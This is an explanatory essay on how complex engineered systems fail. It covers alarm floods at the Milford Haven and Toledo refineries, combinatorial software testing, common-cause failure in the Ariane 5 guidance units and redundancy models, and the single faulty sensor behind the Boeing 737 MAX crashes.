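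Alarm overload can develop without anyone intending it. An engineer who wonders what would happen if a vessel overfilled can add a high-level alarm to a computerised control system for almost nothing. Leaving the alarm out is harder to justify, because an investigator might ask about it after an accident. Giving it a low priority is also hard to justify, since few people want to be responsible for marking a warning of danger as unimportant. A culture of safety had grown up in the industry after the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in England, and *Managing alarms to eliminate overload* (Process Engineering, 2002) argues that this culture contributed to the overload at Milford Haven.

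Plants also need alarms. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a particle accelerator's control rooms, says alarms are needed because there are too many parameters and components for people to monitor unaided. But it warns that a badly designed alarm system can create more problems than it solves.

The trouble comes from adding up alarms that people have judged one at a time. In normal running, most of the 2,040 are silent, and the designer of any one of them can reasonably picture an operator with nothing else to attend to. In an upset, many of them go off together because the same disturbance passes through many parts of the plant. A blocked column can produce a high-level alarm, then a high-pressure alarm, then more alarms from the flare system. All of them may be accurate. As ISA's *From managing to optimizing alarms* explains, operators in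 a flood cannot pick out the important alarms from the duplicates and the irrelevant ones. (ISA, the International Society of Automation, publishes one of the main standards on the subject.)

Alarm priorities are supposed to show the operator what to look at first. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021), a review that cites the Texaco explosion, gives the usual recommendation of 5 per cent of alarms at high priority, 15 per cent at medium and 80 per cent at low. By that rule, about 100 of the refinery's alarms would have been high priority, but nearly 1,800 were. If alarms of each priority went off in proportion to their numbers, about 240 of the final 275 were high priority, and an operator who started with those would still have had most of the list to deal with.

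Reducing the number of alarms is hard, even when everyone can see that there are too many. Honeywell's *Synopsis* of an engineers' colloquium in 1997 describes the Sizewell nuclear plant in England, which had already programmed its system to downgrade some alarms according to the state of the plant and to replace groups of related alarms with a single one. Without these measures, the system would have averaged about 6,500 alarms a day. Routine maintenance generated many of them. The operators were used to frequent alarms and resisted reductions.

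### How quickly the combinations grow

Having so many alarms also increases the number of interactions an operator might have to consider. Perrow's list of complex properties includes control parameters that can affect one another. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs among *n* parameters, so ten parameters make 45 pairs. If each of the refinery's 2,040 alarms stood for a separate parameter, there would be 2,079,780 pairs. One more alarm would add 2,040 pairs, and an engineer who reviewed the new alarm by itself would not consider any of those added pairs.

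The number of combinations grows even faster when they involve more than two items. Suppose a machine has 20 switches, each either on or off. Its 190 pairs of switches have four possible settings each, or 760 in total. Its 1,140 groups of three have eight settings each, or 9,120 in total. All 20 switches together can be set in 2 to the power of 20, or 1,048,576, ways.

A plant with two million pairs of parameters doesn't necessarily contain many dangerous interactions, because most pairs in a refinery have no physical connection that matters. The temperature of a pump bearing in one unit, for example, may never affect the level of a tank in another. The 275 alarms at Milford Haven were certainly not 275 faults. There are more alarms than independent quantities, because a single tank may have one alarm for a high level and another for a very high level. One bad sensor can also set off several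 alerts, as happened on the Boeing 737 MAX.

This is why an operator should not answer alarms one by one. *OperAItor* (2026), a study in which language models run a simulated chemical process with 22 alarms, argues that automatic operators, too, must respond to the underlying condition of the process rather than treat each alarm as a separate goal. Twenty-two alarms form 231 pairs, which an engineer could go through in a few days, but nobody is going to go through two million pairs.

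The count of pairs is therefore an upper limit on how many combinations somebody who knew nothing about the plant might have to check. Good knowledge of the plant rules out most of them. Only evidence can show how many dangerous combinations remain, and the best evidence comes from software.

### Software failures usually need few conditions

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked how many conditions have to occur together before software fails. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, give the example of a microwave oven whose control module fails when someone sets the power to "High" and the time to 20 minutes. The failure requires both settings, so someone who tested every power level at one cooking time, and every cooking time at one power level, could easily miss it.

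The researchers analysed 329 error reports from the development of a large system for gathering and storing scientific data at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, and compared the results with earlier studies of other software. One study covered 15 years of medical device recalls. Testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97 per cent of the flaws for which there was enough information. Only three of the recalls involved flaws that took more than two conditions to trigger, and the most complicated took four. In early versions of the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of the documented failures, and none took more than six.

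Kuhn and colleagues found that failures in the two sets of software already in use were, if anything, easier to trigger than those in the NASA system, which was still in development. They would have been harder to trigger if testing had removed the easy faults before release and left only those that need rare combinations. A failure with a simple trigger can still be serious. On the warship USS *Yorktown*, a zero in one database field led the software to divide by zero, which brought down the network and disabled the ship.

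NIST has found that one or two factors cause most software failures and that progressively fewer failures need three or more, a pattern it calls the interaction rule. NIST reports that it has not seen a failure involving more than six factors, though software theory does not rule one out.

### Eight tests for 20 switches

The finding is useful because one test covers many small combinations at once. Each test sets all 20 switches, so it covers one setting for each of the 190 pairs. A tester can cover all 760 pairwise settings with eight tests.

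In the first test, every switch is off. In the other seven, each switch is on in exactly four, and no two switches are on in the same four. There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, so 20 switches can all have different sets. Any two switches are both off in the first test. They are both on in at least one other test, because two sets of four tests out of seven must overlap. And because their sets are different but the same size, each switch is on at least once while the other is off. The eight tests therefore cover all four settings of every pair.

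Mathematicians call such a table of tests a covering array. If no fault in the machine needed more than two conditions, these eight tests would trigger every fault that the million complete settings could trigger. A tester would still need a way to recognise a wrong result.

Covering combinations of more inputs takes more tests. For a device with 20 inputs and ten values for each, Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of values for any four inputs. That is a lot to write by hand, but software can generate them. Testing every combination of all 20 inputs would take 10 to the power of 20 tests. Kuhn and colleagues suggest covering combinations of four to six inputs, depending on how dependable the software has to be. Testing pairs alone isn't enough, because in studies cited by Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) it would have found between 50 and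 97 per cent of faults.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this kind of testing "effectively exhaustive", but adds that it cannot guarantee finding every defect. Continuous quantities such as temperature are one difficulty, because a tester has to divide the range into a few bands and assume that the software treats every value in a band alike. If a fault appears only within a narrow part of one band, the tests may miss it.

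### Why a refinery is harder to test

The software studies give some reason to doubt that accidents need enormous combinations of faults, and Milford Haven fits this fairly well. The valve was stuck, the display was wrong, the drum emptied slowly, and its outlet pipe had corroded. Perrow also counted four failures at Three Mile Island. But such counts depend on the analyst, who could add the storm or the decision to keep running. Kuhn and colleagues tried to establish a fixed method of counting conditions in software failures, but nobody has established one for plant accidents.

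The evidence also tends to leave out the most complicated failures. Researchers can count the conditions behind a failure only if somebody has worked out how to reproduce it. In the study of medical devices, only 109 of 342 recalls of software-controlled devices had enough information. A failure that needed nine conditions would be rare and hard to diagnose, so it would be especially likely to be among the other 233. Kuhn described the early data as "certainly not conclusive" on a NIST web page that summarised six studies, one of which used errors that researchers had planted.

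Time is a more basic problem in applying the results to plants, because nearly every part of a refinery depends on the order and duration of events. With a steady flow into a column, a shut valve at the bottom does no harm for a minute but is dangerous after an hour. A list of settings doesn't show how long the valve has been shut. Kuhn and colleagues say their method may be less effective for software that depends on sequences of events, including real-time software, which has to respond as things happen. They mention the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, where a complex series of events left critical processes waiting for one another.

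Some of the conditions at Milford Haven also weren't inputs that a tester could set. Corrosion had thinned the pipe over years, which even thorough testing of the control software would not have revealed. Software is also unusually easy to test to failure. A programmer can run 20,000 tests overnight, but a refinery cannot overfill its columns that many times. It can use a simulator, but the simulator reproduces only the connections its makers knew about and leaves out the forgotten ones, which worried Perrow most.

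Even with a limit of four conditions, there would be about 720 billion groups of four to search among 2,040 parameters, before considering the values each parameter might take. In software, a covering array makes such numbers manageable because every test checks many groups at once. Engineers who assess a plant on paper have no equivalent and must use their knowledge of the process to decide which groups to examine.

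A failure that depends on only a few conditions can still be hard to understand while it is happening. When a tester finds that two settings together cause a crash, the rest of the system is usually behaving normally, but the operators at Milford Haven had to find the few relevant facts while the consequences were setting off hundreds of alarms. A better view of the process would have helped them more than a complete list of the combinations that cause failures. HSE notes that the control-room graphics did not provide the necessary overviews. A display that compared the flow into the column with the flow out of it would have exposed the blockage, whatever the control system indicated about the valve.

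### Limits on alarms, and whether plants meet them

Alarm guidance has improved a good deal since 1994. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) developed its guide, EEMUA 191, with advice from HSE and first published it in 1999. The two international standards for the process industries, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, are aligned with it. The guide's fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), has sections on avoiding alarm floods and on measuring the position of actuators, the devices that move valves. ISA-18.2 first appeared in 2009. *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016) is its current edition, and ISA has begun work on another revision.

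An article in Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, lists typical targets that plants take from these documents, often word for word. The following figures are from the version on the website of Emerson, a maker of control systems.

| Measure | Target | Level that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator per day | Under 288 | Over 432 |
| Average alarms per operator in 10 minutes | 1 to 2 | Over 3 |
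| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | Over 10 |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | Over 5% |

Just before the explosion, each operator at Milford Haven was getting about 125 alarms in ten minutes. Even at the upper limit of ten, operators may be able to keep up only for a short time, and only if the alarms are simple, according to Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips*. ISA acknowledges on its blog that not everyone agrees with these numbers and that the right figure depends on the process and on how complicated the responses are.

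A plant could also meet a limit on the alarm rate by deleting useful warnings. HSE's present guidance therefore begins with the individual alarm. Under *Why is alarm management an issue?*, every alarm should be relevant to the operator, have a defined response, and leave the operator enough time to carry it out.

Many plants appear to miss the targets by a wide margin. *Facts at your Fingertips* describes rates of thousands of alarms a day or more as common in the chemical process industries, and ISA mentions reports of averages above 1,000 an hour. Both are general statements from people in the trade, without a known sample. In a 2016 bachelor's dissertation, Hills compared two companies' alarm records with the standards and found that the companies assigned high priority about five or six times too often. Two companies are too few to generalise from, but they erred in the same direction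 as Milford Haven.

The best-documented recent case is the fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, which killed two workers, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, on 20 September 2022. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, counted 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before the fire. Problems in several units had caused vessels to overfill, and naphtha, a flammable liquid, overflowed into the fuel gas system. Two employees released a vessel's contents to the ground, and the vapour caught fire. The Board found that excessive alarms had contributed to delays and errors in the response to the overflow.

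The 3,712 alarms in 12 hours averaged about 52 every ten minutes. The refinery would have needed six operators, sharing the alarms evenly, to keep each below the limit of ten. Yet a monthly average could have made this flood look acceptable. If one operator's console had received all the alarms in those 12 hours and one alarm every ten minutes for the rest of a 30-day month, its monthly average would have been about 1.8 every ten minutes, which is within the target.

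The U.S. Chemical Safety Board noticed this weakness. Its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* records that the Board told the refinery to adopt EEMUA's guidance on alarm rates after an upset and to stop relying on a single figure averaged over a month. According to the same summary, the refinery's owner then revised its alarm policy. The company now measures alarm floods daily and monthly, and staff review the consoles that exceed a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

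## Ariane 5, 1996: backups that failed from the same cause

The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up on 4 June 1996, little more than two seconds after it lost its guidance. No operator could have stepped in in that time, whereas the operators at Milford Haven had about five hours to find a stuck valve. The rocket carried a backup guidance unit for such an emergency, but the same error had stopped the backup a fraction of a second before it stopped the main unit.

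The mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions chaired the inquiry. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), gives the sequence of events with unusual certainty because searchers recovered both guidance units from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad in French Guiana, and investigators read the details of the error from the units' memories.

### A calculation with no use after lift-off

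Each guidance unit, or inertial reference system, used gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out the rocket's orientation and speed. It sent the results to the flight computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. The two units had identical hardware and software. One was active while the other ran on standby, and the flight computer would switch to the standby unit if the active one reported a failure.

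Before launch, a unit has to work out which way is down and which way is north, a process called alignment. The calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still, so its results mean nothing once the rocket moves. The software nevertheless went on aligning for about 40 seconds after lift-off, because of a requirement more than ten years old. On earlier Ariane rockets, a countdown might stop in its last few seconds, after the units had switched to flight mode. Repeating the normal alignment would take 45 minutes or more, and the launch window might close before it finished. Keeping the function running until the ground equipment regained control allowed the launch team to restart the countdown quickly, which they did once, in 1989.

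Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. The engineers kept it so that the software would stay the same as on Ariane 4. The board presumed that the engineers had not wanted to change software that worked well.

One number the function calculated, the horizontal bias, depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted this number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot go above 32,767. On Ariane 4, the value could not reach that limit during the 40 seconds. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value exceeded the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off, roughly ten seconds before the function would have switched itself off.

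The programmers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent, and because they believed that these variables either had a physical limit or stayed well within the permitted range. This was true of the horizontal bias only on Ariane 4. The project's partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables.

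### Two healthy units switch themselves off

The specification required a unit that had any software error to report the failure, save the details and shut down its processor. The backup unit did this first. The active unit had the same error within the next 72 milliseconds and shut down too, so the flight computer had no working unit to switch to.

The active unit's last transmission included diagnostic data, which the flight computer read as flight data. The numbers seemed to show that the rocket was pointing the wrong way, so the flight computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air pulled the boosters loose. This triggered the self-destruct system, which worked as designed.

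The common-mode connection was the software that both units ran. Both units measured the same motion, so both calculated the same oversized number. Each unit contained a second common-mode connection, a single processor that handled both alignment and guidance. An error in the alignment function, which no longer served any purpose, could therefore stop the guidance that kept the rocket on course.

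The continued alignment was an interaction that somebody intended but that later became unfamiliar. The software's reviewers did not realise what the function might do in flight. The flight computer's misreading of the diagnostic data was also a complex interaction, similar to the false missile warnings at NORAD, where a test message had the same format as a real one. The misreading probably mattered less than it seems to, because the board concluded that the loss of the mission was inevitable once both units had stopped. Even if the flight computer had recognised the diagnostic data, it would still have lacked information about which way the rocket was pointing.

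It is harder to say which part failed. Perrow defines a system accident as an interaction of several failures, but the board described the two guidance units as "still healthy" when they switched off. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that accidents can also happen when working components interact unsafely. The Ariane 5 accident fits their description better than Perrow's, unless a mistaken design assumption counts as a failure.

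The shutdown rule was reasonable for the random hardware faults its designers had in mind. If a chip burns out in one unit, that unit should stop and let the other take over, since the second chip is unlikely to burn out at the same moment. The board criticised a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. Identical units share any design error, so handing control from one to the other repeats the failure.

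A realistic test would have exposed the error. The supplier could have put a unit on a turntable and fed it simulated acceleration signals for the new trajectory. The engineers had also planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software substitutes. They argued that the units would already have passed their own tests and that the artificial signals would be too imprecise to check the navigation. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought testing the whole system mattered more than precision. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the guidance software with the actual trajectory. The failure required only two conditions, which nobody had tested together: alignment after lift-off and a fast gain in horizontal velocity. This simple trigger agrees with NIST's finding that most software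 failures have simple triggers.

### What a backup is worth

Ariane 5 lost its guidance to a common-cause failure. The beta-factor model is the simplest way to calculate the effect of such failures. Suppose a system has two channels, each able to do the whole job, and each fails with probability *p* when needed. A share β of these failures comes from causes that disable both channels together, so this happens with probability β*p*. The remaining failures are independent. Each channel fails this way with probability (1 − β)*p*, so both do with probability ((1 − β)*p*)². The probability of losing both channels is therefore about β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

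If *p* is 0.001 and β is 0.1, common causes contribute 0.0001 and independent failures contribute 0.00000081. For three channels, the independent-failure term is cubed instead of squared.

| Number of channels | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

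So a designer who assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of 100 with two channels and by a factor of 100,000 with three. Adding the third channel reduces the risk by less than 1 per cent. Halving β would nearly halve it, far more than any number of extra channels could do. Zio (2025) warns in lecture slides that analysts who leave out dependent failures will grossly underestimate the risk.

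Engineers estimate β from records of past failures, and when the records are short, the estimate can depend heavily on a single event. Suppose the records for paired pumps contain 90 occasions when one pump failed alone and 5 when both failed from a shared cause. Of the 100 pump failures, 10 were common, so β is 0.1. If the records were a tenth as long, with 9 single failures and no double failure, β would be zero and the backup would look almost perfect. With one double failure, β would be 2 out of 11, or 0.18, and the backup would look rather poor.

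Real records have this problem. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the database that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses for commercial nuclear plants. It contains 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020. Complete common-cause failures fell from 25 to 2. This is good for the plants, but Ma and colleagues expect the lack of data to make estimation increasingly difficult. Analysts start with a general estimate and adjust it to the records for each kind of component, so when there are fewer records, the result depends more on the starting estimate.

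A single value of β hides differences between types of equipment and between causes of failure. Ma and colleagues report that the starting estimates for valves are 20 to 100 per cent higher than the general ones, while those for pumps and generators are 40 to 70 per cent lower. For one class of motor-driven pumps, about 1.1 per cent of failures in a pair affect both pumps, but the figure for failures with environmental causes is about 3.5 per cent.

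The beta-factor model also simplifies by assuming that a common cause disables every component in the group, according to *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a PTC software manual. The Commission's database supports a more detailed method, the alpha-factor model, which estimates separately how often a failure affects exactly two components, exactly three, and so on. O'Connor and Mosleh call it one of the most widely adopted methods in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*. It describes a group of four pumps in which two fail together more accurately than the beta-factor model does, but it needs even more data.

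Neither model would have helped much with Ariane 5, because both assume that failures happen by chance, with some probability. On the new trajectory, each guidance unit was certain to fail, and any identical spare would have failed too. β was therefore 1 for that error, which records of worn pumps could not have shown. In 2024, the Commission asked researchers to study whether operating experience could provide estimates for digital control systems, including redundant software. They had not finished when Ma and colleagues wrote in 2026.

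### Twenty-seven programs for one task

If identical software fails identically, the natural remedy is to have different people write the software for each channel. Researchers first proposed this in 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, all the programs run at once, and the system acts on the majority result. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two different programs controlling its flaps and slats, and Swedish railways used two programs for signals around Gothenburg.

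The method's reliability depends on whether programs written separately also fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave students at two American universities the specification for part of an imaginary anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and produced 27 programs. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests. In 1984 they ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a separate, thoroughly checked program.

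Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 125 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact mathematics this makes no difference, but computers round numbers, so the answers were wrong in borderline cases. More than one student forgot a possible arrangement when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. The students shared these mistakes even though they came from two universities and had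 varied backgrounds. The most experienced real-time programmer among them wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other people's.

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson's experiment had not tested the method properly. They thought that the programmers had worked too casually, that the acceptance tests were too small, and that a stricter development process would have prevented most of the faults. They cited their own later experiment with six programs, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

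In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a vote goes wrong when several programs fail on the same input, which quite different faults can cause, so counting identical faults is the wrong measure. The experiment with six programs had not tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. Knight and Leveson's programs were also more reliable than those in the earlier Los Angeles experiments that had published failure rates. The strongest part of the reply is that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, tested 20 programs from four universities and also found that their failures were not independent.

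The reply also contains figures that favour N-version programming. On average, a single program in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed about 700 times in a million tests, while a group of three failed about 40 times. If failures had been independent, the group would have failed about once. Voting therefore removed more than nine-tenths of the failures, but left roughly 40 times as many as independence would have. Knight and Leveson claimed only that calculations based on independence were too optimistic, not that the method was useless. They also warned that their result came from one small program and might not apply to others.

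Knight and Leveson counted a group of three programs as having failed whenever at least two of them failed, even if the wrong answers differed and the voter could have noticed. One of the critics' objections was that a group should count as having failed only when its programs agreed on a wrong answer. The right definition depends on whether the system can stop safely. In the Gothenburg signals, a disagreement between the two programs turns the lights red and the trains wait. A rocket 30 seconds into its flight cannot stop safely, so losing its guidance data is as bad as getting false data.

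Separately written software might have saved Ariane 5. Two teams would still have worked from the same specification, which omitted the new trajectory and required a shutdown after any error, and both programs would have continued alignment after lift-off. But the second team might have protected the conversion or allowed more room for the number, and one working unit would have been enough.

Testing cannot show how far to trust such an arrangement when failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the reliability life-critical systems need. Knight and Leveson estimated that their million tests represented about twenty years of use. Showing that a system fails no more than once in a billion such cases would take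 thousands of times as many tests.

Cost used to be the other obstacle, since five versions of a program cost about five times as much as one. Shape of Code reports that people are experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. But programs written by the same model, or by similar models, may share mistakes, as the students' programs did.

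### A fire among the cables

Channels with different designs can still fail together if they run through the same room. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a candle to check for air leaks where cables passed through a wall, and the flame ignited the sealant. The fire spread along the cables and disabled much of the plant's emergency cooling equipment, including systems meant to back each other up. Zio cites the fire as an example of a common-cause failure. In Perrow's terms, the main problem was proximity. The pumps and valves had different functions and stood in different places, but their cables ran close together. A fireproof wall between the cables might have helped, but using different software in each channel would not have.

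### Whether redundancy makes matters worse

Some critics go further and argue that backups can cause accidents. Perrow, again drawing on Hagen of *Nuclear Safety*, calls redundant components both the main source of common-mode failures and the main defence against them. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who applied Perrow's theory to the handling of nuclear weapons, also argued that adding backups can make a system less safe.

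A backup needs something to detect that the first copy of a part has failed and switch to the second, and both copies then depend on that switch. Staff have to test and maintain the extra equipment, and they can make the same mistake on both copies, as they did with the closed valves at Three Mile Island. Dulac and colleagues also credit Perrow with showing that redundancy encourages people to take risks.

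The usual example is the 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor, where sheeting installed as a precaution came loose and blocked the coolant. The accident shows that a safety device can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. But it is weak evidence that duplicate parts lead to unforeseen interactions, because the sheeting did not duplicate any other part and Perrow did not count this as a system accident.

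Ariane 5 is better evidence because the rule that a guidance unit should shut down after any error made sense only if a second unit could take over. No sensible designer would let a rocket's only guidance unit switch off in flight because of an error in a function that was no longer needed. The backup made shutting down look safe, but both units ran the same software, so the same error could disable both. The board recommended that such units keep sending their best estimates whatever happens.

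Even so, the beta-factor calculation suggests that backups are usually worth having. With β at 0.1, two channels fail together about a tenth as often as a single channel fails. The equipment that switches between them would have to be nearly as unreliable as a channel to cancel the benefit. But the calculation also supports part of Hagen's and Perrow's complaint. More than 99 per cent of the remaining double failures have a common cause, so the operators still face failures that are rarer than ordinary breakdowns but disable everything at once.

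Dulac and colleagues accept most of what Perrow wrote about redundancy but object that he treated it as the only way for engineers to make a system safer, even though many other safety measures simplify the design. The Ariane board's first recommendation was such a measure. Engineers were to switch off alignment immediately after lift-off and run only the software needed in flight.

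## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019: one sensor feeding several functions

On the Boeing 737 MAX, nine functions that did different jobs relied on a single sensor, and a false reading from it disturbed them all, whereas the two guidance units that failed on Ariane 5 backed each other up. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed southeast of Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, the sensor on the left side of the nose read far too high from around take-off. The pilots had only minutes to work out that the shaking control column, the disagreeing displays and the repeated dropping of the nose had one cause.

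### What the sensor measured and what used it

The angle of attack is the angle between a wing and the air flowing towards it. Increasing the angle adds lift until the air stops following the wing's upper surface and the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. The 737 MAX measures the angle with two small vanes, one on each side of the nose, that swing to line up with the airflow.

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's final report on Lion Air 610, describes two electrical devices inside each sensor that measure the vane's angle separately. One supplies the computer that works out the stall warning. The other supplies the unit that calculates airspeed and altitude for that side and also passes the angle to a flight control computer. Having two devices protects against a fault in one device or its wiring, but if the whole sensor is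 misaligned, both measurements are wrong.

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, also used the sensor. The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, in redesigned housings that tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted (flaps are extendable wing sections that add lift at low speed). Only one of the two flight control computers ran MCAS at a time, using the sensor on its own side. The left computer ran it on the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight.

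The table traces the false reading through the aircraft. It draws on KNKT's descriptions and, for the last three rows, on the Ethiopian investigators' final report on flight 302, EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

| Function | Effect of a falsely high left reading | What the pilots perceived |
|---|---|---|
| Stall warning | The computer calculated that the wing was close to stalling | The captain's control column shook, and the first officer could feel it in his own |
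| Minimum-speed marking | The calculated minimum rose above the actual speed | A red and black danger band spread over the captain's speed scale |
| Airspeed and altitude corrections | The left values came out too low | The two pilots' displays differed, which set off alerts for speed and altitude |
| Flight director, which shows where to point the nose | The left guidance was wrong | The captain's guidance bar dropped, and on flight 302 it disappeared at times |
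| Control feel | The system changed the force needed to move the column | The column felt different, and a feel-pressure light could come on after 30 seconds |
| MCAS | The stabiliser moved nose-down, again and again | The trim wheel turned, the column grew heavy and the nose dropped |
| Autopilot | It aimed for the false minimum speed | The nose went down, and then the autopilot disconnected |
| Automatic throttle | It stopped receiving valid commands | Thrust stayed high, with no explicit alert |
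| Yaw damper, which steadies the aircraft | It probably made weaker corrections | The aircraft rolled gently from side to side |

Perrow's heater linked only two functions. In the 737 MAX crashes, the pilots felt some symptoms, saw others and heard others, and several also have more familiar causes. For example, a blocked air-pressure probe can make two speed displays disagree.

### Lion Air 610

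Maintenance staff had already treated the symptoms as separate faults on the night before the crash. For several days, warning flags had been appearing in place of the captain's speed and altitude readings. On 28 October, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. Later tests found an intermittent break in the old sensor's wiring that depended on temperature. The aircraft's computers had detected bad data from that sensor and withheld the captain's readings. The replacement sensor read about 21 degrees too high, but the computers accepted its data as valid, which made it worse than the old one. KNKT found that the engineer had not recorded the values from the installation test, and that his photographs of the test showed a different aircraft.

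On the next flight, to Jakarta, the column shook throughout and MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose. The crew eventually used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, and turned the trim wheel by hand for the rest of the flight. In the maintenance log, they recorded the speed and altitude disagreements and the feel-pressure light, but not the shaking column or their use of the cutout switches.

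An engineer in Jakarta flushed the left air-pressure equipment to fix the disagreements and cleaned an electrical connector on the feel computer to fix the light. Both systems then passed their tests, but he had treated one fault as two and left it unrepaired. The troubleshooting guide for the speed disagreement ranked the left angle-of-attack sensor fifth of six likely causes.

Flight 610 took off the next morning. The captain's control column began to shake as the nose wheel left the runway. Within about half a minute of lift-off, the first officer had reported that both the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Brief or minor warnings about the take-off configuration and the automatic brakes added to the confusion.

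The first officer asked the air traffic controller what altitude the radar showed. The controller answered 900 feet, while the captain's display read 790 and the first officer's 1,040. The altitude on a controller's screen comes from the aircraft's transponder, which takes it from one of the aircraft's two air data systems, so the answer was not an independent check on the cockpit displays. The first officer later asked for the speed, which was a better check because the radar system calculates it from the aircraft's movement.

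About two minutes after lift-off, the flaps finished retracting and automatic trim moved the stabiliser nose-down for ten seconds. The aircraft lost about 600 feet. The captain asked for the flaps again, and extending them kept MCAS from acting. Nothing in the transcript suggests that the crew knew why the aircraft had become easier to fly. The flaps retracted again a couple of minutes later, with no recorded discussion, and MCAS resumed, activating more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The captain reversed each movement with the trim switches on his control wheel, but using them also reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later.

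The captain called for the emergency steps for unreliable airspeed within a minute of lift-off. The first officer could not find the checklist at first and did not begin reading it until more than four and a half minutes into the flight. That checklist matched the symptoms the crew had noticed first, but the runaway stabiliser checklist would have led them to the cutout switches.

After about ten minutes, the captain asked the first officer to take over. The first officer's trim inputs were mostly shorter than the captain's and did not cancel MCAS's nose-down trim. In less than a minute, the stabiliser went from 5.4 to 0.3 on a scale where lower numbers mean more nose-down trim. He was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force as the aircraft dived.

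### Ethiopian 302

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 quickly found the correct switches. The left angle-of-attack reading had jumped to 74.5 degrees within a second, while the right one stayed near 15. EAIB notes that the stall computer then calculated a left minimum speed above 340 knots, the aircraft's maximum operating speed, and that no check rejected this result.

The captain tried twice to engage the autopilot, failed, and asked what was going on. On the third attempt, the autopilot engaged for 32 seconds and lowered the nose to gain speed, because the false minimum speed was higher than the speed it was supposed to hold. The aircraft began to descend, and the autopilot disconnected.

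The flaps then finished retracting, and MCAS activated twice. After the second activation, the first officer suggested using the cutout switches and the captain agreed. The crew switched them to cutout about 38 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabiliser, and a third activation had no effect. But the stabiliser was still at 2.3 units, compared with 4.6 before MCAS acted, so the pilots had to pull with an average force of 94 pounds for two and a half minutes to keep the nose up.

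The fault also made this harder by disrupting the automatic throttle. The flight management computer detected that the left and right speeds differed and stopped sending the throttle valid commands. The only sign was a small label that read "ARM" when it would normally have changed to "N1". The engines stayed near take-off thrust, and the aircraft exceeded its maximum speed. An overspeed warning sounded while the shaking column warned of a stall. The higher speed also increased the force of the air on the stabiliser, which probably explains why the first officer could not move the trim wheel by hand.

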